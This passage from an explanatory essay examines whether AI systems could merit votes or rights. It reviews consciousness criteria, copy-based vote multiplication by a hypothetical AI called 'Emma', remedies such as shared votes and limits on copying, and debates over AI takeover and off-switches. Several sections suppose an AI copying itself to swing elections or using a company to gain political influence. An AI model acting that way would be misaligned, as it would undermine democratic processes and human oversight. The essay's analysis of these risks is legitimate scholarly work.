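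Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think this test is too strict, because it implies that the interests of young children and people with severe intellectual disabilities deserve no political consideration. They find it more plausible to ask whether a being is conscious, meaning that it can experience things like pleasure and pain. They judge that existing AI is not conscious in this sense. Many animals are conscious, so consciousness cannot be the only condition for a vote.

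A rule that gave conscious AI systems the vote would also be hard to apply. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that experiments can measure what an AI does but cannot determine, without further interpretation, whether it experiences anything. An election office would therefore have to decide which systems are conscious, a question that scientists cannot settle by testing alone.

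Asking AI systems whether they have a claim to a vote would not help much, because a model that has learned from human writing can argue persuasively for rights whether or not it has any experiences. The same limit applies to *A Universal Declaration of AI Rights* (Tomlinson and Torrance, 2026), in which several language models proposed rights for AI and combined their proposals into a set they could all accept.

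### The ability to take part

A stricter reading of the all-subjected principle starts from the idea that law claims legitimate authority over those who must obey it. This claim makes sense only if those subject to the law can follow rules and judge whether the authority is legitimate.

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg expect AI to manage the first of these eventually. They cite research which found that self-driving cars would have difficulty complying with Dutch traffic law because its rules are often vague or conflicting. But they see no reason why better systems could not learn to interpret those rules.

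They are much less sure about legitimacy. People rarely jump off tall buildings and rarely commit murder, and an outside observer might see the same regularity in both. But people avoid jumping because the fall would hurt them, while many obey the law partly because they accept its authority. An AI could obey every law without having any view on whether the lawmakers had a right to make them.

Their paper predates ChatGPT. Language models can now apply legal standards to evidence, as the three chatbots on the University of North Carolina's mock jury did, and write a competent essay on unjust laws. The first ability therefore looks much closer, but writing an essay does not prove that a model holds the opinions in it. Jang and colleagues' agents changed sides easily, which suggests that they had no settled view.

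Democracies do not test the moral reasoning of adult citizens, so requiring an AI to pass such a test before it could vote would treat it differently from human voters. This is defensible for now, because experience with other people supports trusting adults without a test, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems.

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that a plausible account needs both kinds of condition, as well as the right relation to the community. Like an animal, a machine that could suffer but not form political judgements would have interests that others should take into account, but it could not use a ballot. A machine that reasoned well about justice but felt nothing would have nothing of its own at stake. Emma would meet both conditions if her mind is like an adult's.

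### One mind against a city

Suppose a city with a million human voters gives a vote to Emma, an AI that can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can reproduce exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

If Emma and each of her copies can start one new copy an hour, there are 1,024 Emmas after ten hours and 1,048,576 after 20. They could then outvote all the humans in the city combined.

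Emma would need far fewer copies in a close election. Suppose 400,000 people vote and split 210,000 to 190,000. Emma could reverse the result with 20,001 copies voting for the losing side, and she would have that many within 15 hours. If each copy costs $10 to run on polling day, she would spend about $200,000.

In *Robot rights rule* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015), the law professor Ryan Calo asked whether the law should take away a sentient machine's right to copy itself or its right to participate in democracy. In *Robots need civil rights too* (The Boston Globe, 2017), he imagined an AI that made ten million copies of itself a second. At that speed, Emma would outnumber the city's voters in about a tenth of a second.

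The city cannot easily dismiss the copies as fakes, the way Event Horizon could dismiss accounts that one person had set up to gain extra votes. Under two principles of non-discrimination that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on brain cells or computer chips and however they came to exist. Each copy matches the first Emma in abilities and experience, so it seems to have an equally good claim to a vote.

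### Sharing a vote, waiting or limiting copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what people would accept if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, anyone who made duplicates might have to share their voting power with them. The million Emmas would then have one vote between them, and Emma would gain no voting power by copying herself.

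This seems fair on the first day, when the Emmas are identical. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is another instance, Emma was only ever due one vote. But after ten years in different jobs, the copies may disagree about almost everything, and each would still have about a millionth of a vote, under a division that only the first Emma chose. The city would also have to decide how different a mind must be before it counts as a new one. A board that allows one vote per AI model faces the same difficulty.

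If AIs could vote, one could gain votes by copying itself, and a minimum voting age would only delay this. *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences* describes a hypothetical 17-year-old AI that wants to be president of the United States and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, the AI is 35 and can run for president, and its copies are old enough to vote.

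The delay would at least give the city time to change its laws, but the city would have to choose how to measure age. If it counted calendar years, Emma could store her copies as files and start them on their eighteenth birthday. If it counted years of experience, she could run them faster. At 1,000 times human speed, 18 years would pass in less than a week, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human minds. Waiting is also harder to justify for a copy than for a child, because a copy of an adult mind is mature from the start.

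Another option is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom compare AI copying to a world in which people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. In that world, governments would probably intervene, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond covering each child's needs or by issuing a fixed number of permits.

A loose limit on the number of digital citizens would only slow its growth. A city that began with 1,000 digital citizens and let their number rise by 10% a year would have more than a million after 73 years. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that to enforce a strict limit, society would have to be able to monitor any hardware that could run digital minds, including private computers. To protect privacy, a digital mind could do the inspecting, report whether it had found a crime, and then forget everything it had seen.

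Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if somebody makes illegal copies of an AI, the law might limit the copies' political power, even though their moral status is the same as anyone else's. That would remove the incentive to make them, but it would also penalise the copies for something their maker did.

Having copies of an AI share a vote works better with a limit on copying. Sharing stops anyone from winning the next election by making copies, and the limit keeps the number of copies low enough for the city to later give separate votes to those that have become different people.

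### Separate chambers, partial votes or no vote

The city could instead have two councils, one elected by humans and the other by digital citizens, and require both to approve every law. The Emmas could then never outvote the humans, but they could outvote the other digital citizens, so the city would still need a rule on copies.

Giving humans and AIs separate councils with vetoes also favours whichever group does better under the existing laws. If humans own all the property when the councils begin, the human council can keep it that way. Shulman and Bostrom warn that anyone defending special privileges for humans should ask whether the defence resembles past doctrines of racial supremacy. Separate electorates would be open to that comparison.

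Partial votes are meant to deal with doubt about whether an AI is a person. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers this option in *Debatable AI Persons*. An AI with a 15% chance of deserving a person's full rights might get 15% of a vote. This does little to stop an AI from gaining votes by copying itself. Emma would need about 6.7 million copies instead of a million to outvote the whole city, which would take three more hours if each copy made another every hour.

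Shulman and Bostrom also consider designing digital minds that want to protect human rights and institutions, so that humans would be safe even as a small minority. They ask whether engineering someone's consent this way is wrong, and note that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences. But whoever chose the preferences of a million new voters would also choose the winners of future elections.

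The simplest answer is to give AI systems no vote. This does them no harm if they have no interests that matter. If they do, they could still be protected in other ways, as children are. The comparison is imperfect, because children can expect to vote when they grow up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make it easier for AI to take over.

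### The Rights Monster

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that AI systems should have almost no rights of their own. Erik Hoel writes about consciousness, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

Legal systems distinguish between natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, and juristic persons, such as companies, which have some of the same rights because this is useful to society. Scholars traditionally trace the distinction to Pope Innocent IV, who held in a commentary of 1250 that a monastery could have rights, but of a different kind from a human being's because it had no soul.

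Hoel and Aguirre argue that humans have natural personhood because each is a lasting subject of good and bad experiences. To qualify, an AI would need a unified consciousness that lasted over time, included strong positive and negative feelings, and belonged to one particular self. They think the way current neural networks are built makes any consciousness unlikely, and that even if it were present, it would be the wrong kind to make the AI a person.

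They think this problem is worse for the most advanced systems, which work like swarms. If hundreds of instances share a job and shut down within the hour, none of them will still be running at the next election, and it is unclear whether the group has a single point of view to express.

The point about swarms is a good reason to deny them votes, but it does not apply to a single AI that runs for years and keeps its memories. The claim about neural networks is less certain because it depends on which theory of consciousness is right. If Naaman and Pasquale are correct that evidence about consciousness always needs interpretation, an AI's design also cannot settle whether it is conscious.

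### Machine-run companies and human control

Hoel and Aguirre also worry about AI systems gaining rights through companies. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel writes that there are proposals in Delaware and elsewhere to allow companies led and run by AI. Companies have acquired many of a person's rights over the centuries, and an AI in charge of one could use all of these rights, which in the United States include spending money to influence elections. If the city refused Emma a vote, she could run a company and spend the $200,000 on advertising instead.

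Hoel argues that rights inevitably reduce human control over AI, because their purpose is to free their holders from control by others. An AI can also plead for more rights, which a company can do only through people. He and Aguirre therefore expect even limited rights to lead to full ones.

The history of companies offers some evidence against that prediction. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which includes the vote. Brakel opposes both for AI, but notes that the first modern company became a legal person in 1602. Companies still generally have no vote in public elections, so lawmakers can evidently grant some rights and withhold others. The comparison is limited, however, because an AI system might be able to make a million copies of itself overnight, which no company can do.

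Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control all AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that courts be able to see how they reached their decisions. The first recommendation is incompatible with an AI vote, because either a person controls how the AI votes and so has two votes, or nobody does and the AI is outside human control in at least that respect.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) replies that rights and control can coexist. It argues that American law could recognise some future AI systems as natural persons and still require an off-switch, provided the switch suspended a system reversibly and saved its state. The law already balances one person's rights against other people's safety and sets procedures for doing so.

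That answers the claim that any AI rights would make a dangerous system unstoppable. It works less well if the AIs can vote, because an official could decide an election by suspending 20,001 Emmas the night before. The city would have to restrict the off-switch around polling day, just when a hostile AI would have the most to gain.

Hoel would prefer to avoid the moral problem by building AI that cannot be conscious. He calls such systems "qualiaphobic" and says in *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* that no current or future theory should predict that they have experiences. This standard is demanding because, as Bostrom and Shulman observe, many existing theories, taken literally, imply that even extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree.

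Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) take the firmer position, in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can grant or deny rights, which would rule out a vote for Emma too. They also argue that robot rights would work like corporate rights, which have increased the political influence of wealthy companies at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Someone who thinks a machine could be conscious might still accept this second argument.

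### Whether to close the question for good

Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, argues in The Regulatory Review that the American state laws denying AI personhood are premature because they have no expiry or review date. He does not think current AI deserves rights, and writes that no existing system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He contrasts the American laws with Britain's approach to animal sentience, under which a standing committee advises Parliament as the science develops.

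Rost also fears that such laws will discourage research. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its money to promote gun control. Studies of gun violence remained legal, but funding for them fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. He admits that the AI bills do not restrict research money, so the comparison shows only that institutions sometimes go further than a law requires.

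A legislature can repeal these laws at any time, so they are less final than Rost suggests. But a review date would require legislators to re-examine the evidence, and it has little downside, since the ban would stay in force until then. A review might not change every legislator's mind. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, the sponsor of Ohio's bill answered "imago dei", the belief that humans are made in God's image.

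A scientific review could not settle whether AIs should vote, though, because even if researchers established that Emma was conscious, she could still make a million copies of herself within a day. A legislature could sensibly review AI's legal protection every ten years and refuse to consider AI voters until it had a workable rule on copies.

### Moral status, personhood and membership

Arguments about AI votes often run three questions together. One is whether an AI has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Another is whether it is a legal person, which Kurki's *Legal Personhood* describes as a being that holds rights or duties under a legal system, or at least can hold rights. The last is whether it is a member of a particular body. The answers can differ, as they already do for others:

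| | Moral status | Legal person | Votes in city elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dog | Yes, on most views | Rarely | No |
| Company | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Emma | Yes, if she is conscious | No | No |
| SKAI | No good evidence of it | No | No, but it has a seat on a board |

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons and can split up. A state could, for instance, make an AI system pay for harm it causes from a fund in its own name without letting it vote.

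The public may draw similar distinctions. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 50 experts forecast public opinion in a world where digital minds exist. Their median forecasts were that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30% would support wider civil rights for them.

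Citizens may vote in their own interest, but directors have to act for the company, and a personal stake in a decision is a reason for them to stand aside. The two democratic principles therefore give nobody a claim to a seat on a board. Kazakhstan's government could elect SKAI without needing to believe it was conscious, and if SKAI turned out to be conscious, it would have no better claim to its seat than any other resident of the country.

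Emma might have a stronger claim if she worked for the company. German law gives employees up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, partly because the boards' decisions govern their working lives. A court would first have to accept that Emma was an employee, and the company would need a rule on how to treat copies of Emma before the next staff election.
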